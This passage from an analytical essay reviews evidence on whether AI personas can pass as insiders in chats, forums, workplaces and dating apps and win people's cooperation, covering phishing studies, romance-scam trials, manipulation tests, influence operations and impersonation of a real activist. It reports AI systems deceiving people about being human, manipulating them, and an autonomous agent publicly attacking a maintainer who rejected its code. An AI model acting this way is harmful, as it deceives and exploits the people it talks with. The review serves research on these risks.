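Suppose Dan asks Marek which junction the car stopped at. Say the real Marek has a 90 percent chance of remembering, and an impostor with no information has a 5 percent chance of guessing correctly. A correct answer is then 18 times as likely from Marek as from the impostor. But if the friends discussed the breakdown in the chat, an impostor who can search it might be right 80 percent of the time, and the ratio falls to about 1.1. A wrong answer also becomes weaker evidence of an impostor. It was 9.5 times as likely from the impostor as from Marek (95 ÷ 10) and is now only twice as likely (20 ÷ 10), because Marek forgets 10 percent of the time.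 Access to the messages can therefore make a good question a poor test without anyone in the group noticing. The numbers are invented, and how worried Dan should be also depends on how common impostors are.

In the experiments, access has helped less than this suggests. When Shi and colleagues gave their trained Llama a memory drawn from the person's messages, its rating on personal topics rose from 3.50 to 4.17, but its rating on general topics fell slightly and its pass rate rose by only two points. All three changes are small enough to be due to chance. Guo and colleagues found that looking up old messages helped most with opinions, while training on them helped most with everyday style. Adding older messages brought the system's wording closer to the volunteer's until it had about eight years' worth, after which adding more didn't help.

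The Personal Imitation Game had the biggest archive of the three, but its system failed to use what it had. In one round, the author mentioned New Orleans, where he and the judge had been to a bachelor party, and the judge identified him by it. The system received the same exchange and did nothing with it. Wellyanto and colleagues had removed names and sensitive conversations from the archive to protect the other people in it, and had instructed the system to keep to the topic. Either may have contributed to the failure. Someone who had stolen the archive would not impose these limits, and newer models are better at finding what matters in a long record, so these results probably understate how much access to an archive would help a system today.

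Access is also getting easier. Wellyanto and colleagues report that in August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. The people who message with that user get no notice and cannot opt out. One member can now give a model access to several years of a group's messages for an innocent reason, such as finding an address.

Models have no access to what a group never typed. In Shi and colleagues' chats, questions about current events, such as a recent Super Bowl half-time show, or about where the person was at that moment consistently exposed the models. A model that can search the web could now answer the Super Bowl question, but it still couldn't identify who fell asleep on the sofa during the show unless somebody had posted a photo.

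### Arriving without a past

All four studies tested the impersonation of a known person, using models from 2024. Only Guo and colleagues compared friends directly with strangers, and they found that friends are harder to fool. The other three studies are consistent with that finding but do not prove it. Judges in all four knew that some of what they read was an imitation, whereas people in a real group chat rarely suspect it. But unlike people in a group chat, the judges could not phone the person being imitated, or wait a week and ask again.

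A newcomer has no earlier messages for the group to compare with new ones, but still has to build a history with the group. There is some evidence that a model can build one when it doesn't have to hide that it is an AI.

In February 2026 Leonardo Borges, an engineer, began adding an agent called Liv to group chats with his friends, eventually nine of them. Liv ran on a version of Anthropic's Claude at least several months older than those of late 2026, and it kept a memory between conversations. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes what happened over two months. In one conversation, a member tried to get Borges's bank details out of Liv and have it order a pizza. Days later Liv posted a joke about it. Another member was hurt that Liv had not reacted to a photo of her baby. Some members came to call Liv "one of us".

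The joke about the bank details depends on what Clark calls personal common ground, which Liv acquired in the usual way, by being there for the original incident. But Liv's memory was patchy. When a friend asked if it knew what day it was, Liv said Valentine's Day and did not mention that it was also Borges's birthday.

This account comes from one engineer, who built the system, introduced it to his own friends and studied it himself. His friends may have been lenient with it. They also knew that Liv was a machine, so nobody was checking its life story for inconsistencies. An AI newcomer passing as human would need to invent a job, a home town and a reason for never meeting in person, and keep them consistent for as long as the friendship lasted.

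In a group that exists only in text, such a newcomer should find it easier to pass as time goes on. After a year, most of what the members have in common would be in messages the model had seen, and it could search them more thoroughly than any human member could. In a group like Dan's, the newcomer could read every message and still fall behind, because the others would keep coming back from weekends away with new jokes nobody had explained in the chat.

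## From being accepted to winning cooperation

Claim 5 of the worry is that acceptance leads to cooperation, but there are several steps between the two. A newcomer who has read every message in a group's chat may be good company and still never get anything from its members. People believe someone when they accept what that person says as true, and they like someone when they enjoy that person's company. They trust someone when they are willing to rely on them with something at stake, and they comply when they do what the person asks. Any of these can happen without the others. Dan's friends like him and believe what he says, but since what happened on the motorway they may not trust him to fill the tank. An employee may comply at once with an email from a manager she neither likes nor trusts.

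Compliance also depends on what the request could cost. Giving a stranger's answer in a quiz costs almost nothing. Installing an app takes a few minutes, while handing over a password can do lasting damage. At the top of the scale, people can lose their savings to a false friend, or their standing in a group by vouching for one. Suppose complying brings a benefit b if the other person is genuine and a loss c if they are not. It is then worth complying only if the chance p that they are genuine is high enough:

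p > c / (b + c)

Suppose pleasing a friend is worth £10 to you. If the friend is a fraud, installing an app they recommend wastes £2 worth of your time, so you need to be only 17 percent sure they are genuine. To lend them £500, you would need to be 98 percent sure. But if they promise you a profit of £1,000 on the £500, 33 percent is enough. These amounts are invented, and few people do this calculation before answering a message. Still, the formula shows why agreeing to a small request is poor evidence that someone would agree to a large one, and why a fraudster who promises large profits can succeed with less trust.

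### A week with two strangers

The most direct test of whether a model can turn trust into compliance comes from research on romance-baiting scams. Fraudsters in these scams spend weeks building a friendship or romance by text message before steering the victim into a fake investment. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, where trafficked people do much of the typing under threat of violence. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 held more senior roles, such as team leader or money launderer.

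The insiders described three stages: making contact, building trust and taking the money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff worked on the first two. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, for example to polish and translate messages or draft replies to victims. The researchers heard of no syndicate that had handed the whole trust-building stage to a model, and insiders said the main obstacle was that forced labour still cost less. Senior specialists always handled the last stage, in which they had to read a victim's mood and deal with resistance as it arose.

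Scammers who befriend their victims evidently find it easier to win trust on a large scale than to get payment. That doesn't prove a model couldn't collect the money too, since a syndicate has other reasons to keep most of its workers away from it.

Gressel and colleagues then simulated the trust-building stage. For a week, 22 people, mostly from a university community, chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day each. They thought both partners were human. One was a member of the university's staff, and the other was an AI system that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and used OpenAI's GPT-4o for tasks such as summarising earlier chats. Both models are several generations behind those of late 2026. The partners had similar invented backgrounds and followed the same broad plan, and on the seventh day each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

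Afterwards, participants filled in standard questionnaires about each partner. They trusted the model more than the human overall (p = 0.007), and the difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and feelings of connection (p = 0.020). The model also scored higher on reliability and on a scale designed for online trust, but those differences could be due to chance (p = 0.076 and p = 0.085). Compliance was 46 percent for the model's request and 18 percent for the human's.

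Those percentages imply that about ten of the 22 participants complied with the model and about four with the human. With so few participants, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 65 percent for the model and from 7 to 39 percent for the humans. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but whether it is depends on how many participants complied with both partners, because only those who complied with just one count as evidence of a difference. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the model, six people favoured the model and nobody favoured the human, a split that chance alone would produce about 3 percent of the time. If nobody complied with both, the split was ten to four, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 18 percent of the time.

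The human partners and the model also made different requests. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the model recommended a productivity app, each with its own pretext, and some participants may have had more use for the productivity app. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew, for lack of time or interest, according to the researchers. Everybody had both kinds of partner, so the withdrawals don't obviously favour the model, but they left a sample of people willing to message strangers every day. If the dropouts count as refusals, the rates fall to 31 percent for the model and 12.5 percent for the human partners.

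The human partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their ordinary jobs. Gressel and colleagues grant that real scammers, who have months of practice and far more at stake, would probably do better. The participants also knew they were in a university study, so requests may have seemed safer than they would in an unexpected text from a stranger. The trial is decent evidence that a 2025 model could win more trust than these human partners did. It is weaker evidence that the extra trust produced the extra compliance, and almost no evidence about requests that could ruin someone.

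When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI system, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since people reinterpret odd moments once they know there is something to explain. But participants must have noticed those moments to reinterpret them. The model forgot one participant's name and at another point introduced itself a second time, and people accepted its excuses. They apparently had enough information to tell the partners apart but no reason to use it until the researchers told them, like the activists who never thought to look up a comrade's birth certificate.

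### A single email

A phishing email tries to trick its recipient into opening a harmful link or giving up a password. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the email to one person. These experiments test how well a stranger can win that person's cooperation by sounding familiar for a paragraph or two, without first building a friendship.

For *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 people, recruited mainly around universities, who had agreed to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing. Adapted spam got 12 percent of its recipients to click on a link, compared with 54 percent for emails by human experts. The rate was also 54 percent for emails that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote using information a search tool had found about each person, and 56 percent when humans could correct the emails. Claude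 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and is several generations old.

The match with human experts is less impressive than it sounds. As Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) explained in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, an earlier version of the paper, the experts sent all 25 people in their group the same email, offering a place in a research project that would suit almost anyone at a university. The experiment compared one good general email with many individual ones. With about 25 people in each group, the true rates could easily differ by 20 points either way. If the tie is real, knowing about people's latest projects gave the model no advantage over the experts' knowledge of what academics like to receive. In Clark's terms, communal common ground would have worked as well as something closer to personal common ground.

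A larger field test gave the human and the models the same information. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) worked with a German university that was running phishing training for about 7,700 employees. They ran small models (3 to 14 billion parameters) on their own computers. These were far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. For comparison, a senior researcher spent up to seven minutes per person finding information on the web and writing an email by hand.

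| Email | People it reached | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by the researcher | 99 | 24.2% |
| Personalised by the models | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by humans | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by GPT-4o | 1,735 | 3.7% |

Czybik and colleagues divide by the number of emails sent, which puts the models' click rate at 10.0 percent, and conclude that personalisation almost tripled the rate. But everyone who received a personalised email had information about themselves online, while most people who received a generic one did not. Among people with an online profile, about 7 percent clicked on GPT-4o's generic email and about 5 percent on the human one, with about 300 people in each group. On this fairer comparison, personalisation by a model multiplied the click rate by 1.5 to 2.

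More information didn't help the models. Among the third of recipients with the longest profiles, only 6.3 percent clicked on a personalised email, hardly more than clicked on the generic ones. The models had paraphrased the longer profiles and wandered off their subjects, so fewer concrete details reached the final emails. With the same sort of material, the researcher got more than twice the models' overall click rate. Part of a human's skill here may be knowing which single fact to mention, as Marek does when he says he will get the train. Stronger models might well choose better. The experiment also probably understates the danger elsewhere, because the university had warned its staff to expect phishing.

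Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, varied the amount of insider detail directly. They asked 180 American workers for facts about their jobs, which GPT-4o used to write up to eight emails for each worker. The participants knew that every email was a simulated attack, and said what they would do if they received it. They said they would open the link 31.9 percent of the time when an email mentioned only the workplace, and 43.0 percent of the time when GPT-4o was also given their name, job title, duties, a colleague's name and a shared project. Because these are stated intentions, the difference between the two percentages is more informative than the percentages themselves.

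The participants also explained what had put them off. One was told to bring their lesson plans, but they don't make lesson plans. Another found the email's greeting "way too white collar" for the people they dealt with. Others complained of flattery or an overly friendly tone. Participants who mentioned the channel nearly always said it counted against the email, since a real colleague would have phoned or used the office chat. GPT-4o had plenty of facts about these workplaces but not about their habits, and a wrong guess about a habit could undo the benefit of a correct fact.

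An older study, *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024), tested roughly 9,000 employees of a large American university with emails that seemed to come from inside the organisation. Emails written by a model now about three years old or more did as well as those by the university's communications professionals, including when they appeared to come from a supervisor's stolen account. Some people not only clicked but also typed in their login details. Thirty-four of them later answered questions about why, and one of the main reasons they gave was the sender's identity, which a stolen account provides however the message is written.

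Vulnerability also varies with the audience and the offer. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 108 older volunteers one to three AI-written emails each. The models that wrote them came from five companies and were all at least a year old. Twelve people clicked on at least one email. The study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that such emails can work on this group but not whether a model writes them better than a person.

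### Arguing someone round

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) studied live chat, where people can answer back, unlike in an email experiment. They recruited 1,242 people online. Some took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question and earned money for correct answers. Most quiz takers had a chat partner who pushed them towards one answer, sometimes the wrong one. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person, who earned money for succeeding. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI system and might be misleading them.

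Participants gave the answer their partner wanted 67.5 percent of the time with Claude and 59.9 percent with a human. When the partner was pushing the wrong answer, the figures were 45.7 and 35.4 percent. Some participants would have chosen the wrong answer anyway, so the gap between Claude and the human partners is more informative than either figure. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude was more persuasive because it wrote with more conviction.

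Claude's influence also faded as the quiz went on, while that of the human persuaders did not. Liu and colleagues attribute this to people discovering that the model was unreliable. Gressel's participants received only one request, at the end of a week in which their partner had asked only for conversation. Unlike a fraudster who vanishes with the money, an impostor who wants a group's continuing help has to deal with what members learn from the first favour.

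AI developers test their own models for this kind of influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 3 Pro, a late-2025 model that the company's newer models have since overtaken. The 10,101 participants, in Britain, the United States and India, each considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third read cards that argued for one side. The others discussed the subject with Gemini, which had secret instructions to argue for one side and, in half of these chats, to use manipulative tactics as well.

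The researchers measured changes of opinion and then asked for two kinds of commitment, one involving small sums of money. On public policy, Gemini did better than the cards at shifting opinions and getting people to agree to sign a petition, but not at getting them to donate part of their payment for the study. On health, it did not reliably win either commitment. Investment was the only topic on which it reliably persuaded more people to commit money, in this case a bonus of about a pound or a dollar that they believed might double. This fits the idea that people need less trust to agree to a request when it promises them a profit, though the three tasks differed in other ways.

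Instructing Gemini to manipulate people raised the share of its public policy replies that contained a manipulative tactic from 8.8 to 30.3 percent, but the two versions were usually about equally successful. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of mind, while disparaging other people was associated with more. Success with one population is also a poor guide to success with another, since results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures.

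The cards are a weak comparison because they can't answer questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether Gemini was more persuasive than a person. Some social-engineering tests have no human target at all. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) uses eight models and analyses 18,648 conversations in which one model played a scammer and another played the victim. These simulations are safe and cheap, and can show what a model will write. They can't usefully measure compliance, because a simulated victim has no real money at risk.

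### Knowing the group or paying attention

Very little of this success seems to have required an insider's competence. In the week-long trial, the model posed as a freelance programmer or a social media consultant from India, and the participants came from 12 countries. The participants shared no group whose jokes or silences the model had to understand. If either partner had more local knowledge, it was probably the human partner, who worked at the university whose community many participants belonged to.

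The model's advantage more likely came from the attention it gave. Participants sent it 70 to 80 percent of all their messages. One described the partner as "a very good listener", and another said the conversation was almost addictive. The human partners had working hours set aside for chatting, so they were not simply too busy. But the model's software was built to restart a conversation that had gone quiet, and a person may struggle to seem interested in everything a stranger says for a whole week. The comparison may therefore have measured how attentive each partner was more than how well each understood people.

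Human scammers also avoid needing inside knowledge. One trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that her persona had worked in the beauty industry, because most men would not ask many questions about it. Someone who approaches strangers one at a time can choose what to be an insider of, but someone joining an existing group, such as a bogus physicist among physicists, has to know whatever the members know.

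The warm attention that won trust could also arouse doubt. One participant briefly suspected that the model was an AI system because its answers were so nice and caring. Francia's participants disliked flattery in an email from a supposed colleague. A stranger getting to know you on WhatsApp can be charming for a week, but the same manner would look odd in a message about the staff rota. Judging which manner suits the occasion takes pragmatic competence, though of a fairly general kind.

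More specific knowledge helps, but messages seem to have some success without it. In Francia's survey, emails that mentioned only the workplace got about three quarters as many stated clicks as the most detailed ones. Evidence from political persuasion is mixed. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that packing an argument with facts mattered much more than tailoring it to the person. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages tailored to someone's personality worked better. Both studies compared ways of arguing for an opinion, which is different from asking a friend for a favour.

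People also cooperate with obvious outsiders, as Wes's friends did when they wrote his cheques for him. Insider competence may matter most for requests that members would grant only to another member, such as a request for a supplier's name or an invitation to the private channel. None of these experiments included such a request. A better version of the week-long trial would recruit people who share a workplace or hobby, give both partners the same amount of time, have them ask for the same thing, and vary only whether the partner knows the group's ways. If that knowledge still made no difference, a group could not rely on its unwritten rules to protect it from a patient stranger.

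### Several people who can talk to each other

All these experiments targeted people one at a time. In a group, an impostor's chance of success also depends on how many members must agree. Suppose each of five committee members has a 46 percent chance of agreeing to a request, whatever the others do. An impostor who needs any one of them, perhaps to get a copy of the membership list, succeeds about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.54⁵). An impostor who needs all five, perhaps to change a rule that requires a unanimous vote, succeeds about 2 percent of the time (0.46⁵).

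Real members don't decide independently, because they talk. A suspicious member can warn the rest, and the chance that somebody becomes suspicious rises with every person approached. If each of eight members had a 10 percent chance of noticing something and warning the others, there would be only a 43 percent chance that nobody gave a warning. Members can also compare what the newcomer has told each of them, as Big Flame did with Rick Gibson. A model that privately tells each member what they want to hear therefore risks having its inconsistencies noticed, which is not a risk with strangers who have no contact with each other.

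Talking can also help an impostor. Once one respected member vouches for the newcomer, the next may not bother to check, and people who see their friends agree to something often go along with it. An operator with a dozen AI personas could have them agree with each other, strengthening a group's beliefs as the infiltrators in Dorothy Martin's group did. However, the personas' shared mistakes might give them away.

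The experiments provide almost no evidence about which of these effects is stronger. Gressel's participants each chatted alone, and Akbulut and colleagues say their method only partly addresses the manipulation of groups. The university employees in the phishing studies could have warned their colleagues, but the reported click rates don't show whether they did. A warning might have helped less than usual in Czybik's study, because everyone who received a personalised email got a different one. Bethany and colleagues describe a real attack on their university that affected seven accounts and cost the university an estimated $73,500. The attackers exploited the trust people already had in the owners of stolen accounts, so they didn't have to win over a group as newcomers.

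The undercover police officers won groups' cooperation, but it took them months or years. To find out whether a model could do the same, researchers would have to introduce a person or a model into groups whose members already know each other, let the members talk privately, and then have the newcomer make a request that needs several of them to agree. Gressel and colleagues limited their trial to seven days to reduce the harm of deceiving people who might become attached to their partner, but a fair test with an established group would probably take months.

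## AI personas in real communities and workplaces

A team at the University of Zurich ran AI personas on r/ChangeMyView, an established Reddit forum, for four months without telling its members. People there post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Anyone who is persuaded awards the commenter a point called a delta. According to Willison, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the project ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and used dozens of accounts. The comments came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, all 2024 models several generations behind those of late 2026.

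Many of the comments relied on invented personal histories. AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces a post in which the forum's moderators described some of these. One account claimed to belong to a rape survivor, another to a trauma counsellor, and another to a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. A separate model inferred the gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics of whoever had started the discussion from their past posts, so that the reply could be tailored to them. According to the moderators, the university's ethics commission had approved arguments based on people's values, and the team switched to arguments tailored to individuals without consulting it again.

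The researchers checked each comment for harm before posting it but wrote none of them. In a draft of their results, reported by iAfrica, they found the comments three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by how often they earned a delta. They also said that no user had ever raised the possibility that AI had written the comments.

Neither finding shows that the personas had become insiders. Users give up nothing by awarding a delta, and a commenter can earn one from a stranger in a single exchange. The comparison with human commenters also favors the models, since many people on any forum quickly write a line or two, while the models tailored their arguments and had an editor. The users' silence is limited evidence because the forum's Rule 3 restricts accusations against other commenters. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to explain that the rule did not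 stop people from discussing the fake accounts.

The forum also suited the models unusually well. Willison describes its rules as extremely well developed, and a newcomer can read them before posting. Judges in the Collective Turing Test thought artificial Reddit threads too formal and polite, but polite, well-organised arguments fit r/ChangeMyView. Users probably wouldn't have challenged the invented biographies either, since few people would ask a rape survivor for proof.

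Reddit's own checks were better than its users at detecting the accounts. The company removed some for breaking its terms of service while the experiment was still secret, and Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* quotes Reddit's chief legal officer as saying that the company had detected many of them. Thirteen were still active when the moderators published their list. The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers, who wrote to them in March 2025 as their ethics approval required.

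The moderators complained to the university, asking it to advise against publication, apologise publicly, and require researchers to get moderators' permission for such studies. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without involving unwitting participants. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter scrutiny, including contact with communities beforehand. But it had no legal power to stop publication, and argued that the study's insights outweighed its risks, which it considered minimal. Reddit banned the remaining accounts and, as 404 Media reported, prepared formal legal demands against the researchers.

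### Crowds with no community

Most AI accounts on social media seem to win much less from other users. One of the first large networks discovered was "fox8", 1,140 Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to write their posts. *AgentRob* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that such bots evade existing content-classification software. Yang and Menczer, who analysed the network in 2023, found it because some accounts had posted ChatGPT's standard refusals by mistake.

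Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine later influence operations that used its Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but not its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. A French advertising agency ran about 70 invented news sites, each with a matching X account, and more than 250 other accounts to comment on the stories. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most drew little visible response. In Kenya, one person had Claude write political tweets in batches of 50, meant to look like spontaneous public opinion, but they never spread beyond the network that posted them. A Turkish company's platform for influencing Malaysian politics managed about a thousand fake accounts, with no sign that real communities had taken up their posts.

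In these operations, people chose the targets and the political line, and used Claude mainly to produce more content. Anthropic's description probably understates what such networks can achieve, because the company often sees them while they are still being built, banned some before they had found an audience, and can't follow the content once it leaves Claude. But the accounts mostly broadcast to people, and adding more of them doesn't bring an operation closer to membership in a community. The operations with the widest reach went through state media outlets, which already had audiences.

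None of these networks settled into a community. The article on malicious AI swarms, published in *Science* in 2026, only forecasts personas that would. But the networks do show that people want to run large numbers of personas and can afford to.

Simulations can't yet show how well a swarm would work. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 80 coordinated agents argued with 200 simulated forum users. After 50 rounds, 35 percent of the users opposed capitalism, compared with 2 percent in a run without the agents. On feminism, opposition rose by only half a percentage point. The simulated users were also language models, given opinions based on real Reddit histories, so the experiment measured how models respond to other models. The paper is from May 2026, so its models are at least half a year old.

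The results also varied with the set-up. In discussions of abortion, groups of 5 or 20 agents had no detectable effect on the 200 simulated users. But in a simulation with 50 users, a single agent whose posts reached all of them raised opposition to abortion from 10 to 43 percent. The results evidently depend heavily on how the software decides who reads what. Real members might stop reading someone who kept making the same point.

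### One stranger at a time

Other operators have aimed their personas at individuals, who can't compare experiences as easily as forum members. In April 2026 Anthropic found that a Chinese company was using Claude to run more than 4,700 personas on over 20 dating apps, which it advertised as entirely human. In two weeks the personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person.

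This is the largest case here in which a model held the conversations without a person reviewing each reply. Users bought coins in the app to pay for the chats, so the personas did get a form of cooperation. But about one profile in four belonged to a real person, whom the company paid to take the video calls and follow users on social media. Some users evidently began to suspect a bot, since the company tracked which ones did. Anthropic reports how many people the personas talked to, but not how many kept chatting, paid, or believed the personas were human. It discovered the operation from the company's use of Claude and banned the accounts.

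American police have bought personas for similar one-to-one work. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* described Overwatch, a product of the New York company Massive Blue. The company says Overwatch's "lifelike virtual agents" infiltrate criminal networks and talk to suspects by text message and on social media. The intended targets also include political activists and "college protesters".

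The personas come with detailed backgrounds. Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots* describes a 25-year-old woman from Dearborn, Michigan, who has Yemeni parents and speaks the right dialect of Arabic, and a shy 14-year-old boy of Ecuadorian descent. Such details are easy to invent, and they don't show whether the woman could hold a conversation with other Yemeni Americans in Dearborn. Nobody has published a transcript that would help to answer that question.

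Pinal County, Arizona, signed a $360,000 contract for up to 50 personas, according to *Wired* reporting relayed by Liberty Nation. After six months, the sheriff's office had made no arrests with them. Massive Blue would not say which departments used Overwatch or how many arrests it had led to. When a county supervisor asked how it worked, the chief deputy said he couldn't go into detail because of trade secrets. It is therefore unclear how closely officers supervise the conversations. The public learned of the product through records requests, not because a suspect or protester had spotted a persona.

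The Marshall Project (2025) compares Overwatch with "Bob Smith", a fictional protester whose Facebook account Memphis police had used years earlier to connect with local activists. Memphis police did this without AI, so the existence of AI personas doesn't show that they work better than human-run ones. WBUR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (August 2026) discussed Massive Blue's offer of personas to departments across the country.

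A more recent police case offers little evidence that AI can pass as an insider. Cole (2026), in *Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child to Lure Out a Suspected Predator*, reported the arrest of a man who had arranged to meet what he thought was a 15-year-old boy. The article's summary calls the boy an AI persona. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Livonia Police Used AI-Generated Teen Photo, Clearview AI and Flock in Sting* (2026), which draws on Cole's account of the police affidavit, an officer in Livonia, Michigan, ran the account and posed as the boy for several days. AI supplied the profile photo, and other software later helped to identify and track the man. No court had yet tested the affidavit's allegations.

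### Jobs, bylines and code

Employers vet newcomers much more thoroughly than dating apps do. They interview applicants, test their skills, and then see their work every week. North Korean operatives have nevertheless obtained remote jobs at Western technology companies under false names, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes how some of them used Claude. The models they used are at least a year and a half older than those of late 2026.

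Here a person held the job and used the model to make up for what they lacked. About 61 percent of the activity concerned the parts of websites that users see, 26 percent was general programming and 10 percent was interview preparation. Anthropic judged that about 80 percent of the operatives' use was consistent with already having a job. The operatives also used Claude to write to colleagues and make sense of workplace customs. Anthropic illustrated this with invented prompts modelled on the real ones. In one, the worker asks what a colleague's cheerful message about the season's first picnic means, and in another, what "^_^" means.

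Someone who needs help with the picnic message has very little of an insider's competence, yet these workers kept their jobs. They could ask the model what a colleague's remark meant and come back with a suitable reply, as long as nobody expected one immediately. A model used this way only has to explain office life to the impostor, not judge when to speak. Remote programmers may also need less small talk than most people, because their employers mainly look at the code.

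The operatives earned salaries and gained access to their employers' systems. Anthropic cites FBI assessments that such schemes earn North Korea hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Anthropic found the accounts through public reporting and information shared privately between investigators, so its report doesn't show whether any colleague had become suspicious. It gives no typical length of employment either.

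Anthropic argues that AI has removed a bottleneck for North Korea, which used to spend years training such workers at elite universities. The evidence is good but one-sided, because workers who could already program and write English would have had less reason to ask Claude for help, so the company saw the least able most clearly. Anthropic's claim that the work satisfied employers rests partly on other people's reporting.

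Anthropic (2025) notes that the scheme began before language models came into use. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for her part in one such operation, which had placed workers at more than 300 American companies, mostly before models were good enough to do much of the work. She kept the companies' laptops at her home so that the workers seemed to be logging in from the United States. Claude can explain unfamiliar cultural references to such workers, but the operation still needed someone in the country to receive the laptops.

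Magazines vet freelance writers less than employers vet staff, since an editor may know a contributor only by email. In 2025 at least six publications, including *Wired* and *Business Insider*, removed articles by "Margaux Blanchard", a freelance journalist who apparently did not exist. *Wired* had published a feature under that name about couples who married in the video game Minecraft. Its editors grew suspicious when the writer could not supply the details needed for the payment system. They ran the article through two AI detectors, which both classified it as human-written, and concluded that it was fabricated only after checking the facts more closely.

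Editors, whose job includes judging writing, had cooperated with Blanchard for some months by commissioning articles. It is unclear who was behind the name or how much of the correspondence that person wrote. The French agency's news sites also carried the bylines of invented journalists, but the agency had invented the newsrooms too, so no editor had to accept these journalists.

Open-source software projects accept code from strangers, but trusted members called maintainers decide what goes in. In February 2026, an AI agent named MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. The agent's profile identified it as an AI, so it was not passing as human. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code because the project had reserved that task for human newcomers. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice.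 Its anonymous owner later said they had mostly left it to run by itself.

The incident lasted a few days, and the agent gained no cooperation. The agent treated the task as a technical problem, but the maintainers had kept it as practice for beginners, so faster code was irrelevant. A person who missed this would probably have apologised and picked another task. The agent's public attack on the maintainer was a sociopragmatic failure of the kind Thomas described, and it harmed the agent's standing far more than the rejected code did.

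### Borrowing somebody's standing

In the most worrying of Anthropic's cases, people linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition movement, had a Claude-based agent pose as a real activist on Telegram to people who already knew him. The agent read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts, including people inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

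The operators set the agent's aims and sources, and a committee approved some of the network's work, but the agent could keep producing material without a person directing each session. The network analysed about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. It also used impersonation accounts to send a made-up news story to more than 30 contacts at once. Anthropic found the operation through its own investigation and banned the accounts. It does not report how long the conversations lasted.

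Anyone who replied could have been in danger if they were wrong about who was writing. The case also extends the evidence beyond the Personal Imitation Game, because the contacts had no reason to expect an imitation. But it is uncertain how often the agent passed, because Anthropic saw the conversations from the impostor's side, and a contact who had doubts might have stopped replying or warned a friend by phone.

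In another case, an operator whom Anthropic links to the Chinese government looked for informants who might have access to Uyghur units in Syria's new army. The operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived, and checked whether the wording sounded right for its intended readers. The operator offered payment for reports on the units and kept up the approach for several days.

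Anthropic describes a recruitment attempt but does not report that anyone accepted. Claude refused some requests, including one to create fake personas on a large scale. As with the North Korean workers, the model helped an outsider sound more like an insider, while a person decided whom to approach and what to offer. The operator was trying to recruit people who already had standing with the units, which is easier than gaining that standing oneself. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was probably a contractor.

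### What the known cases leave out

Very few of these cases came to light because a member of the group noticed something odd in how the persona talked. The Zurich researchers confessed, reporters requested public records, and Anthropic looked at its own customers. *Wired*'s editors caught their impostor after a payment form made them suspicious. Groups may be worse at noticing AI personas than the experiments suggest. As with the undercover police, though, members may often shut an impostor out without leaving any record. Both successes and failures are therefore missing from the record, and there is no way to tell which are missing more often.

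Anthropic's cases are also a biased sample. The company chose them because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical misuse. It can also see only what people do with Claude. One of its surveillance cases, a system built for Mali's intelligence service, ran on local models that Anthropic could not switch off. A careful infiltrator could run a persona on their own computer, where no AI company would see it.

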